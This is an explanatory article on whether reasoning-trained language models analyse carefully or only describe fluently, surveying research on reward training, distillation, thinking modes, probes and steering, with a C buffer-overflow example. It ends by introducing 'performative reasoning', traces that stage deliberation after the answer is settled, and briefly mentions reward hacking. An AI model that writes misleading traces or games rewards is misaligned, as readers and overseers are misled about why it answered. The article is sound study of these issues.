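# Do reasoning-trained language models analyse carefully, or describe fluently?

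## What are prompted and trained reasoning, and what would count as careful analysis?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots and coding assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Around 2022, researchers found that the models answer hard questions better if they write out intermediate steps first. In 2024, companies began to offer models trained to write such steps without being asked. The text of those steps is called the *reasoning trace*, or "chain of thought" in many papers.

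A trace usually reads like a person working through a problem, listing considerations, raising a doubt, rechecking a calculation and then concluding. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) defines reasoning in the everyday sense as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Researchers still dispute whether language models do that, though they no longer dispute that the models can solve hard problems. According to the same article, a team at Apple described the models' thinking as an illusion, and models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, in May 2026, solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. But a right answer can come with steps that had nothing to do with it. This is a practical worry in security work, because a programmer who is told that some code is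 vulnerable needs to know where and why before repairing it.

### Why written steps help at all

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and feeds the text back in to get the next one.

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass numbers through a stack of layers, and they use the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. Many operations within a layer run in parallel, but those that depend on each other's results must run in sequence, and the fixed number of layers limits how long that sequence can be. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and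 Shah, 2026) calculates this limit for Google's Gemma 3 models. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, that can run between one readable token and the next. The chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest Gemma 3 model and at most 11,662 in the largest. These figures may make the limit look looser than it is, because they are upper bounds on what the design permits and every layer uses many of the operations just to add up numbers.

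After writing each token, a language model runs through all its layers again, with everything written so far as input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, in theory, a network's depth limits how many operations can follow one another without written steps, and that writing T tokens can raise this number to T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the simple example of checking whether two points in a network connect, which a standard transformer provably cannot do in general if it has to answer at once. They also show that a few steps relative to the length of the question extend the limit only slightly, while a number of steps that grows in proportion to that length adds a clear new ability.

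The trace also stores intermediate results, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares it to working memory. A model that multiplies 37 by 24 can write down 740 and 148, then read both numbers back and add them to get 888. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), meaningless filler tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel but don't let it perform a longer sequence of operations, because they carry no result forward.

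This is a reason to expect that on long problems the model does some of the work of reaching its answer in the trace. The same reasoning doesn't apply to short problems, because a verdict on twenty lines of code may well fit into the computation behind a single token. The model could then have its answer before it writes any explanation.

### Prompted reasoning

The older way to get a trace is to prompt for one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked examples before the question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt of the time gave only the answer, 11, while theirs also explained that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is eleven. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the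 ordinary example, but after the worked one it wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9. Eight such handwritten examples were enough for most of their arithmetic tests, without any change to the model itself.

Wei and colleagues then tested which part of the method helped. In one variant the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps; in another it gave the answer first and the steps afterwards. Both did about as well as no steps at all, so on those problems the steps helped because of their content and because they came before the answer. Wei and colleagues also read traces by hand. Of 50 right answers from one large model, 48 had sound steps and two had reached the right number by coincidence. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical traces and did worse with them than without, so the paper that named the method had already shown that fluent steps can be poor analysis.

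Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the worked examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model write out its steps, then sent the question and steps back with a second prompt such as "Therefore, the answer is". This raised accuracy on one arithmetic test from 17.7% to 78.7%, but did not improve it on common-sense questions.

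Both methods are *prompted reasoning*, because the model writes a trace only when the prompt asks for one or shows an example. They are now used mostly as baselines. A model that writes long traces by default gains little from being asked for one, and worked examples can even hurt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of the same name, reports that they consistently lower the model's performance.

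### Training by reward

*DeepSeek-R1* is also the most useful account of how a *reasoning-trained model* is made, because the company published its training method. Training starts from an ordinary language model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, each a trace followed by a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one or, for a programming task, runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the trace between the prescribed markers. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts that scored above the average for their question more likely and those that scored below it less likely. To keep each adjustment small, the software caps how much credit a change in probability can earn and penalises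 drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each.

How hard to push each attempt depends on a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group is the set of attempts at the same question, and the standard deviation measures how widely their rewards spread. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets the reward at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This example does the same and leaves out the reward for format, which doesn't affect the result if all eight attempts have earned it. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The right answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. The standard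 deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each right answer therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

These figures use the standard deviation as defined in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. Some software divides by one less, which would give +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate. The rarity of right answers affects the advantages more than this choice does. A single right answer among eight would get +2.65, while six right answers would get +0.58 each. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

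Now suppose the question was whether some code is vulnerable, and the correct answer is yes. One of the two right attempts found the flaw, while the other reached "yes" through a false statement about a different line. Both earn a reward of 1, so both get a value of +1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token of an attempt receives the same value, so training reinforces the false statement as strongly as the statement that identifies the flaw.

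Bad steps do lead to wrong answers more often than good steps do, so training over thousands of questions should make them less common. This works less well when a bad step can easily lead to the right answer by chance. Lucky answers are rare in a mathematics contest where the answer is a three-digit number. But when the answer is either "vulnerable" or "safe", a coin toss is right half the time, so training will reinforce many worthless steps along with the good ones.

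Other schemes do grade each step separately. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published recipes for DeepSeek's first reward-trained model and for Kimi K1.5, another Chinese model, leave out such grading. DeepSeek's reason was that a learned grader invites *reward hacking*, where a model finds ways to score without doing the task. Training for the finished DeepSeek-R1 did include a reward for keeping the trace to a single language and another from a safety filter that read the whole response, but neither checks whether a step is correct.

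The training produced behaviour that looks a lot like care. Accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew longer, and the model began to interrupt itself, with a sudden rise in its use of the word "wait". DeepSeek interprets this as the emergence of reflection and verification. The model was plainly doing something useful, given the scores, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

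### Training on another model's traces

A model can also learn to write reasoning traces from another model. A strong model, the teacher, writes traces for many questions, and a smaller model, the student, learns to reproduce them token by token. DeepSeek made a family of smaller models this way. The student gets no reward for being right.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for security in *VulnLLM-R*, using two larger open models to teach a small student with seven billion parameters. They decided against reward training partly because of its cost and partly because they judged that rewarding the verdict alone makes training unstable and prone to reward hacking. They discarded teacher traces that ended in the wrong verdict and wrote extra guidance for the types of flaw the teachers often got wrong. They also trained on repaired versions of vulnerable code, so that the student would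 have to tell the two apart. Their aim was a model that reasons about what a program does as it runs instead of matching patterns. They report that it handles types of flaw, and a programming language, that were absent from its training, which models without traces did not manage. This is decent evidence against plain memorising, but it only concerns verdicts, and discarding wrong verdicts does not remove traces that reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

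Puduppully and colleagues tested how much a model's accuracy depends on the meaning of the reasoning traces it learns from. They trained very small models, of 124 million parameters, on synthetic school-mathematics problems, where a program can check every step, and varied only the traces. Models trained on traces that belonged to other problems still answered 82% of ordinary test problems correctly, against about 15% for always answering zero, but they succeeded mostly on short problems and failed on ones longer than those in training. On the hardest problems, models trained on lightly scrambled traces wrote no valid traces but still scored 60.1%, against 58.0% for models trained on clean traces. Even with clean training traces, 31.6% of the right answers on these problems came with invalid steps. More than half of those invalid traces had correct grammar and arithmetic, and their only error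 was using the wrong quantities.

These are toy models, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to commercial systems. Puduppully and colleagues also note that an invalid trace does not prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model. But the experiment shows that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it.

### Thinking modes and effort settings

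Some reasoning-trained models have a switch, called *thinking mode*, that turns the trained trace on or off. This lets researchers compare the same model with and without its trace.

The strongest commercial models mostly no longer let users turn thinking off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that a request to disable thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error, and that in the company's tests, a prompt line asking for a direct answer did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from low to max, with no "none". Less capable models still have the option. Anthropic's *Effort* page says that Claude Haiku 5.5 can run without thinking at high effort or below, and OpenAI allows "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. Some open-weight models have it too. *Reasoning effort*, a guide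 from the hosting company Doubleword, lists "none" for Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Clean comparisons of thinking on and off are therefore easier to run on open and smaller models than on the strongest ones.

Reasoning models all still have an effort setting. Anthropic offers five levels and describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that in a coding product, higher effort affects more than the reasoning trace, because the model also reads more files and runs more checks. A comparison of low and high effort on a security task may therefore measure how much code the model looked at.

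Setting the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero removes the separate reasoning trace, but Google Cloud warns in its documentation that reasoning-style text may still appear in the answer. When Gemini does show its thoughts, Google says users see a summary of the raw trace, so readers are judging the steps from a condensed version.

### Analysis and description of the same code

The following C function reads a name from a network packet and stores it. The first byte of the packet gives the name's length.

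```c
int store_name(const unsigned char *pkt, int pkt_len)
{
    char name[32];
    int n;

    if (pkt_len < 1)
        return -1;
    n = pkt[0];               /* length, set by the sender */
    if (n > pkt_len - 1)
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, pkt + 1, n); /* copy n bytes into name */
    name[n] = '\0';           /* mark the end of the name */
    return save(name);
}
```

The function is vulnerable. Here is one way to explain that verdict:

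> This function processes a network packet and copies a name into a fixed-size buffer with `memcpy`, a common source of buffer overflows in C. The data comes from an outside sender, who may be malicious. Weak validation of such input can lead to memory corruption. The code is vulnerable.

And here is another:

> The sender chooses `pkt[0]`, so `n` can be anything from 0 to 255. The second `if` rejects an `n` larger than the rest of the packet, which stops the copy from reading past the end of the packet. No line compares `n` with 32, the size of `name`. A 201-byte packet that begins with the value 200 passes both checks, and `memcpy` then writes 200 bytes into the 32-byte `name`, so the code is vulnerable.

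Both paragraphs reach the right verdict, and nothing in the first is false. Suppose a programmer then fixes the function by adding a line before the copy that rejects any `n` of 32 or more. The first paragraph's verdict would now be wrong, but the rest of it would describe the function as well as before. The second paragraph would no longer fit, because it says the comparison is missing.

The first paragraph is *surface description*, which restates visible features or familiar patterns of a case without establishing what follows from them. *Careful analysis* means reaching a verdict through steps that are true of the case, bear on the question and affect the verdict. A reader can check the first two conditions against the code, but can't tell from the text whether the steps affected the verdict. A model might settle on "vulnerable" because the code contains `memcpy`, then write the second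 paragraph with no effect on that verdict. Another model might work out the sizes internally but write only the first paragraph, so the programmer couldn't tell that its verdict was sound.

### Four tests, and a look inside

Reading the trace cannot show whether a model analysed the code carefully, so researchers test its answers in four ways. The model should name the *root cause*, the specific operation and condition that make the code exploitable, which here are the copy and the missing comparison with 32. Its verdict should survive *meaning-preserving changes*, such as renaming `name` to `safe_name`, which alter how the code looks but not what it does. The verdict should change when the flaw is gone, which researchers check with a *vulnerable-patched pair*, the same code before and after the repair. Finally, the verdict should depend on the written steps, so it should change when an experimenter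 corrupts the step that supposedly supports it.

No single test is enough. A model that answers "vulnerable" to everything will pass any renaming test and fail only on the repaired code. A model that saw a famous bug in training may name the root cause from memory. The test of whether the answer depends on the written steps is the hardest to interpret. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the trace had little influence on the answer in easy tasks, while in hard tasks an error in the trace tended to affect the final answer. The paper acknowledges that the model may have a reliable internal way to solve an easy task, so an answer that doesn't depend on the trace isn't necessarily careless. But anyone who reads that trace to learn the reason for the answer will be misled.

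Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes a passage. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from these numbers. Researchers run the model on many cases, record the activations at a chosen point, say just before the first word of the trace, and note the model's eventual verdict in each case. They train the classifier to predict the verdict from the activations, then test it on new cases. If it predicts well, the activations already contained information about the verdict at that point. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and a good enough classifier may pick up a clue in the question, such as the presence of `memcpy`. Even so, if a probe can read "vulnerable" from the activations before the 32 bytes appear in the trace, the sentence about them did not produce that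 first leaning, though it may later confirm or overturn it.

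## What does training to reason add to a step-by-step prompt?

A step-by-step prompt adds one line to a user's request, while training a model to reason takes thousands of rounds of computation. It is hard to measure what the training adds by comparing accuracy, because the supposedly untrained model often has some trained reasoning too.

### Accuracy with and without the prompt

In 2024, before reasoning-trained models became common, Sprague and colleagues studied how much step-by-step prompting helps. For *To CoT or not to CoT?* they pooled results from over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Asking for steps helped a lot in mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did almost as well answering directly as they did writing out steps, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from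 carrying out calculations, which a symbolic solver, a program built for that purpose, did better.

These results come from old models, but they are a reason for caution in security work. Deciding whether a request is harmful or a source deserves trust rarely involves calculation. Judging code involves some arithmetic, such as comparing 200 bytes with a 32-byte buffer, but working out that this is the comparison to make is not a calculation.

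In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the step-by-step prompt on both ordinary and reasoning-trained models. They used GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times per condition. One condition told the model to answer without explanation or thinking, another told it to "Think step by step", and the third gave no instruction about how to respond.

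Among the five ordinary models, asking for steps instead of a direct answer raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7%). The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. If a question counts as correct only when a model got it right in all 25 attempts, Sonnet still gained 10.1% and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three got worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro down 17.2%.

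Average accuracy and the share of questions a model always gets right can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 25 times out of 25 and another 5 times out of 25. With the step-by-step prompt, it answers the first correctly 24 times and the second 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but it no longer gets either question right every time. A team that relies on a scanner never to miss the easy cases would notice the loss.

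The three reasoning-trained models gained little or nothing from the step-by-step prompt. Accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose perfect accuracy dropped by 13.1%. The prompt still made responses take 20–80% longer, compared with 35–600% for the ordinary models.

The experiment doesn't show how much training to reason contributes, because it compared trained reasoning with trained reasoning plus a redundant request for more. The tests of ordinary models have a milder version of the same problem. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models write out some steps unasked, and that the prompt made little difference for these too.

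### Tasks on which traces help or hurt

One way around this problem is to train models with and without traces on the same questions. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) did this in *Boule or Baguette?* with more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Some models learned to write a formal proof before saying whether a statement was true, and others learned to answer at once. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements needed longer ones.

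Models that wrote a proof usually did better when the statements were varied and each took few steps to settle, while models that answered directly did better when the statements were similar and took many steps. The direct models' largest lead, as much as 50 percentage points, was on a family of puzzles based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two).

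This is surprising because, in theory, written steps should help most when a problem needs a long sequence of operations. The proof-writing models made fewer ordinary mistakes than the direct ones, but on long problems they often failed to reach a verdict. In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Tong and Çakar suggest that long traces dilute the information needed for the answer. The direct models may also have found a shortcut that works for this narrow family of puzzles. All these models learned from ready-made proofs rather than by reward, so the result does not carry over directly to commercial reasoning models. It does show that more steps can make a verdict worse even when every step in the training data was correct.

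Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compared prompting with training more directly. They used pairs of models from the Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Each pair had one reasoning-trained model and one ordinary model, both built from the same *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. The researchers gave the ordinary models a step-by-step prompt. The test was to judge whether the conclusion follows in each of 200 short arguments.

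Both kinds of model did well on arguments where textbook logic agrees with everyday judgement, but the two sometimes disagree. Textbook logic counts any "if" statement with a false first half as true. So from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, it follows that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject that argument, but the reasoning-trained models accepted nearly every argument of this form. Across all the arguments on which the two standards disagree, the prompted models often came closer to everyday judgement. Telling the reasoning-trained models to judge by common sense brought them only part of the way towards it.

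The basic prompt did not say which standard to use, and the models were right by one of them, so it would be unfair to call this a plain failure. But the result suggests that training on problems with checkable answers leaves models with a tendency to apply formal rules that a prompt cannot fully undo. That could matter when a judgement depends on what somebody probably meant, such as whether a request is harmful.

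### Steering a base model

We can't tell from accuracy alone what the training changed. To investigate this, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make a base model reason like its reasoning-trained version without changing the base model's weights.

They began by sorting the sentences in a reasoning-trained model's traces. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to describe each average as a mix of a few recurring patterns. They chose 5 to 15 patterns per model. A language model then read example sentences for each pattern and named what those sentences do, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking (dropping one approach for another).

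Venhoff and colleagues next set out to produce each behaviour in the base model by *steering* it. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to a model's activations while it writes, which pushes the text towards some behaviour. They ran the trained model's traces through the base model and marked each point where the two models would have written different next tokens. At each point, they looked up which pattern was most active in the trained model, then adjusted that pattern's direction so that adding it made the base model more likely to write the trained model's token.

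Finally, they ran both models side by side, with the base model writing the text. The software did not change the base model's activations unless the two models favoured different next tokens. It then identified which pattern was active in the trained model and added the matching direction to the base model's activations. Steering could hardly dictate the answer to a mathematics problem token by token, because so few directions were available.

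The result is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

recovery = (steered − base) / (trained − base)

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is the largest of the reward-trained models. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, its base model scored 61.1%, the steered base model 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%. Steering recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and trained models, or about 60%. Across four reward-trained models and three mathematics tests, average recovery was about 76%, although the software steered only about 5–12% of the tokens. Average recovery was only 11% for models trained on another model's traces. That average seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training; the four models trained only on traces average about 8.5%.

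Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while training on traces installs new ones. This makes sense because reward can only reinforce text the model has written, whereas a model trained on a teacher's traces learns to write things it might never have produced. Control experiments on two of the reward-trained models also support the method. Steering with a randomly chosen pattern cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse than no steering.

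However, the two smallest models and the easiest test raise the 76% figure. On the two harder tests, the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters recovered only 49–60%, which leaves nearly half of the gain unexplained where reasoning matters most. The method also still relies on the trained model, whose activations determine when to steer and in which direction. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for trace-trained models may be low because their method failed to find the right directions.

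An earlier study of a single behaviour helps to explain that low figure. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on traces. They ran traces through the original base model and recorded its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activation across the traces to get a direction.

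Adding this direction to the trained model's activations made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often. Adding it to the base model, whose activations it was derived from, had no such effect. The base model therefore already had a pattern of activity that tends to come before a change of course, but the pattern led to one only after training. If the same holds for other behaviours, steering a base model would do little to reproduce what training on traces achieves, as Venhoff and colleagues found. However, Ward and colleagues studied only one trained model and measured backtracking by counting words. The direction is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

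### New ability, or old ability used more often

If reward training mostly teaches a model when to use what it has, the base model should be able to solve the same problems, only less often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right, a measure called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

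1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, an average of 16%. Given 256 attempts at each, it is almost certain to solve A and has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.98^256) of solving B. Now suppose reward training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero. The average for a single attempt rises to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is much more useful, but it can no longer solve B.

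Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families. Reward-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of its 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of its 25. By contrast, training on a stronger model's traces let a model solve problems that its base could not.

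Pass@k cannot settle the question when the verdict has only two possible values. Random guessing between "vulnerable" and "safe" will be right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so a pass@k test would also have to check the model's reasons.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue and colleagues on a small scale. It identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Another 2,000 training steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. However, both sides of the dispute expect reward training to raise accuracy, so this gain doesn't favour either.

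Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to extend the range of problems that models can solve. A model learns nothing from reward training on problems where its every attempt fails, but those are the problems it would need to learn from to extend its range. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find where its range ended, then trained it on teacher-written solutions to 20 problems near that edge before returning to reward training. Averaged over five models, three rounds of this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points.

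The limit can evidently move, but this is not strong evidence that reward alone can move it, because Yue and colleagues had already found that teacher-written solutions add ability. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer and more carefully controlled reward training extended a model's range. All of these experiments used models that are small by commercial standards, so the same limit may not apply to the systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics.

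A base model may already have learned to reason from the text it was trained on. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) changed only the first two tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's response, fixing them as a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of its reward-trained version. Reward training itself makes such openings much more likely.

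"Okay" works because of its place in the training data, where it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the stage. Starting the response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the replacement and 38.3% for "Okay". They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Accuracy was then 17% with the instruction "Think duck duck goose", compared with 6% without the edit, and 15% with "Think step by step", compared with 12%.

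So the classic prompt works at least partly by cueing a kind of text that was in the model's training data. This also complicates the dispute over whether reward training adds new ability. Olmo-3-7B was trained on machine-written reasoning traces before its reward training began, and some of the ability that reward training seems to bring out of a base model may have come from those traces.

On harder problems, a good opening provides only part of the gain from reward training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Reward training had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of that gain. They then let the base model write everything except the tokens where the two models' first choices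 differed, about 4% of the total, which the trained model supplied. Accuracy reached 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain.

The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the base model, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting such words by fixed rules. None of the rules they tested reproduced the benefit of the borrowed tokens. The useful part of the training is that the model learns to make choices that suit each point in a problem, which inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule does not replicate.

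### Reasoning with thinking turned off

Turning thinking off leaves the separate reasoning trace empty, but the model can still reason in its answer. Comparing the two modes therefore may not compare reasoning with no reasoning, even though both use the same weights. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off. They found 646 on MATH-500, 184 on AIME 2024 and 616 on GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, used none on any of the three.

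These counts are far smaller than the 83,703 such words that Qwen3-8B wrote on MATH-500 with thinking on, but counting words is a crude measure. A model judge found reasoning in 92–100% of answers from three Qwen3 models with thinking off.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much the leaked reasoning is worth. For that, the same researchers trained three versions of one Qwen2.5-7B model. One learned only from reasoning traces, another only from direct solutions, and a hybrid learned from both and had a switch. On MATH-500 they got these results:

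| Version | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on traces | 86.7% | 4,341 |
| Hybrid, thinking on | 86.1% | 4,539 |
| Hybrid, thinking off | 77.4% | 2,971 |
| Trained only on direct solutions | 53.1% | 430 |

Turning thinking on raises the hybrid's score by 8.7 points. The two separately trained versions differ by 33.6 points, so comparing the hybrid's two modes misses about three-quarters of that difference. Part of the 33.6 points may reflect data quality, because the direct solutions and the traces came from different sources. Leakage varies with the task. With thinking off, the hybrid wrote only one such word on all of AIME 2024, and its accuracy fell from 29.3% to 5%.

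Leakage may also explain some odd results on newer models. In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. One of the models, gpt-oss-20B, has levels of reasoning effort instead of an on-off switch.

| Model | Accuracy, thinking on | Tokens | Accuracy, thinking off | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73.9% | 8,900 | 72.3% | 2,400 |
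| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.4% | 3,200 | 63.7% | 1,700 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% | 13,500 | 27.0% | 915 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% | 16,400 | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4% | 19,700 | 24.5% | 800 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% | 26,600 | 18.7% | 14,000 |

Thinking seems to barely change Kimi-K2.5's average score and to lower the averages of both Qwen models. But all three still write thousands of tokens per answer with thinking off. The two models whose answers shrink to under 1,000 tokens with thinking off lose about 12 and 24 points. Six models are too few to establish a rule, and the averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-9B did better on contest mathematics (70.0% against 53.3%) and worse on one of the programming tests (21.6% against 35.9%). A small gap between the two modes is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help if the model reasons in both.

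The same problem affects research that trains a model with thinking off and reports that it improved, because much of the improvement can come from the model returning to its thinking mode. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B with thinking off. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, still short of the original model's 74% with thinking on. They found eight directions in each layer's activations that distinguish thinking on from thinking off in the original model. When they reset the trained model's activations along those directions to the original model's values, 75% of the gain disappeared. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, ran a similar test with a single direction on nine trained versions of three models, and attributed 42–79% of the gains to that direction.

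A model's name also doesn't guarantee that it answers directly. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that Qwen3-4B-Instruct reasons at length even though it was released without a thinking mode. It wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and got 63% right. This casts some doubt on the Qwen3 pair that Ozeki and colleagues used, because the ordinary model in that pair is also a Qwen3 Instruct model.

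A clean comparison changes only one thing. To measure what traces add, researchers can train versions of the same base model with and without them. Tong and colleagues did this, and so did *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, except that its data sources also differed. To measure the effect of reward training, researchers can compare the same model before and after it, with the same prompt and length limit, while allowing for what the base model's training data may have contained. To compare training with prompting, they need to give the earlier version the best available step-by-step prompt or opening. Turning thinking on and off in a hybrid model is a fair test for a customer deciding whether to pay for it, but measuring reasoning this way requires a tight limit on answer length, or at least a count of the tokens written in each mode. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning-trained one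 from another family or generation mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between them.

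## Is the answer settled before the steps are written?

A model that has internally settled on its answer can still write pages that list options, raise doubts and recheck calculations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this *performative reasoning* in *Reasoning Theater*. A reader would naturally assume that the written steps produced the answer. Accuracy scores cannot reveal the problem, because the final answer is the same either way. Researchers have to find out what the model would answer at each point in the reasoning trace, then compare that with what a reader could tell from the text.

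### Three ways to find the moment of decision

Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a model's activations, which of four multiple-choice options the model would finally choose, whether or not that option was correct. They cut the training traces at random points so that the probes would work on unfinished ones. A probe that used the activations at a single token predicted 32% of DeepSeek-R1's final answers, averaged over all points in the trace, which is barely better than guessing. A probe that could use every token so far predicted 88%.

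A powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check for this, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random answers, and it did no better than chance. This check is weaker than it sounds, because a probe that had learned random answers would fail on new questions anyway.

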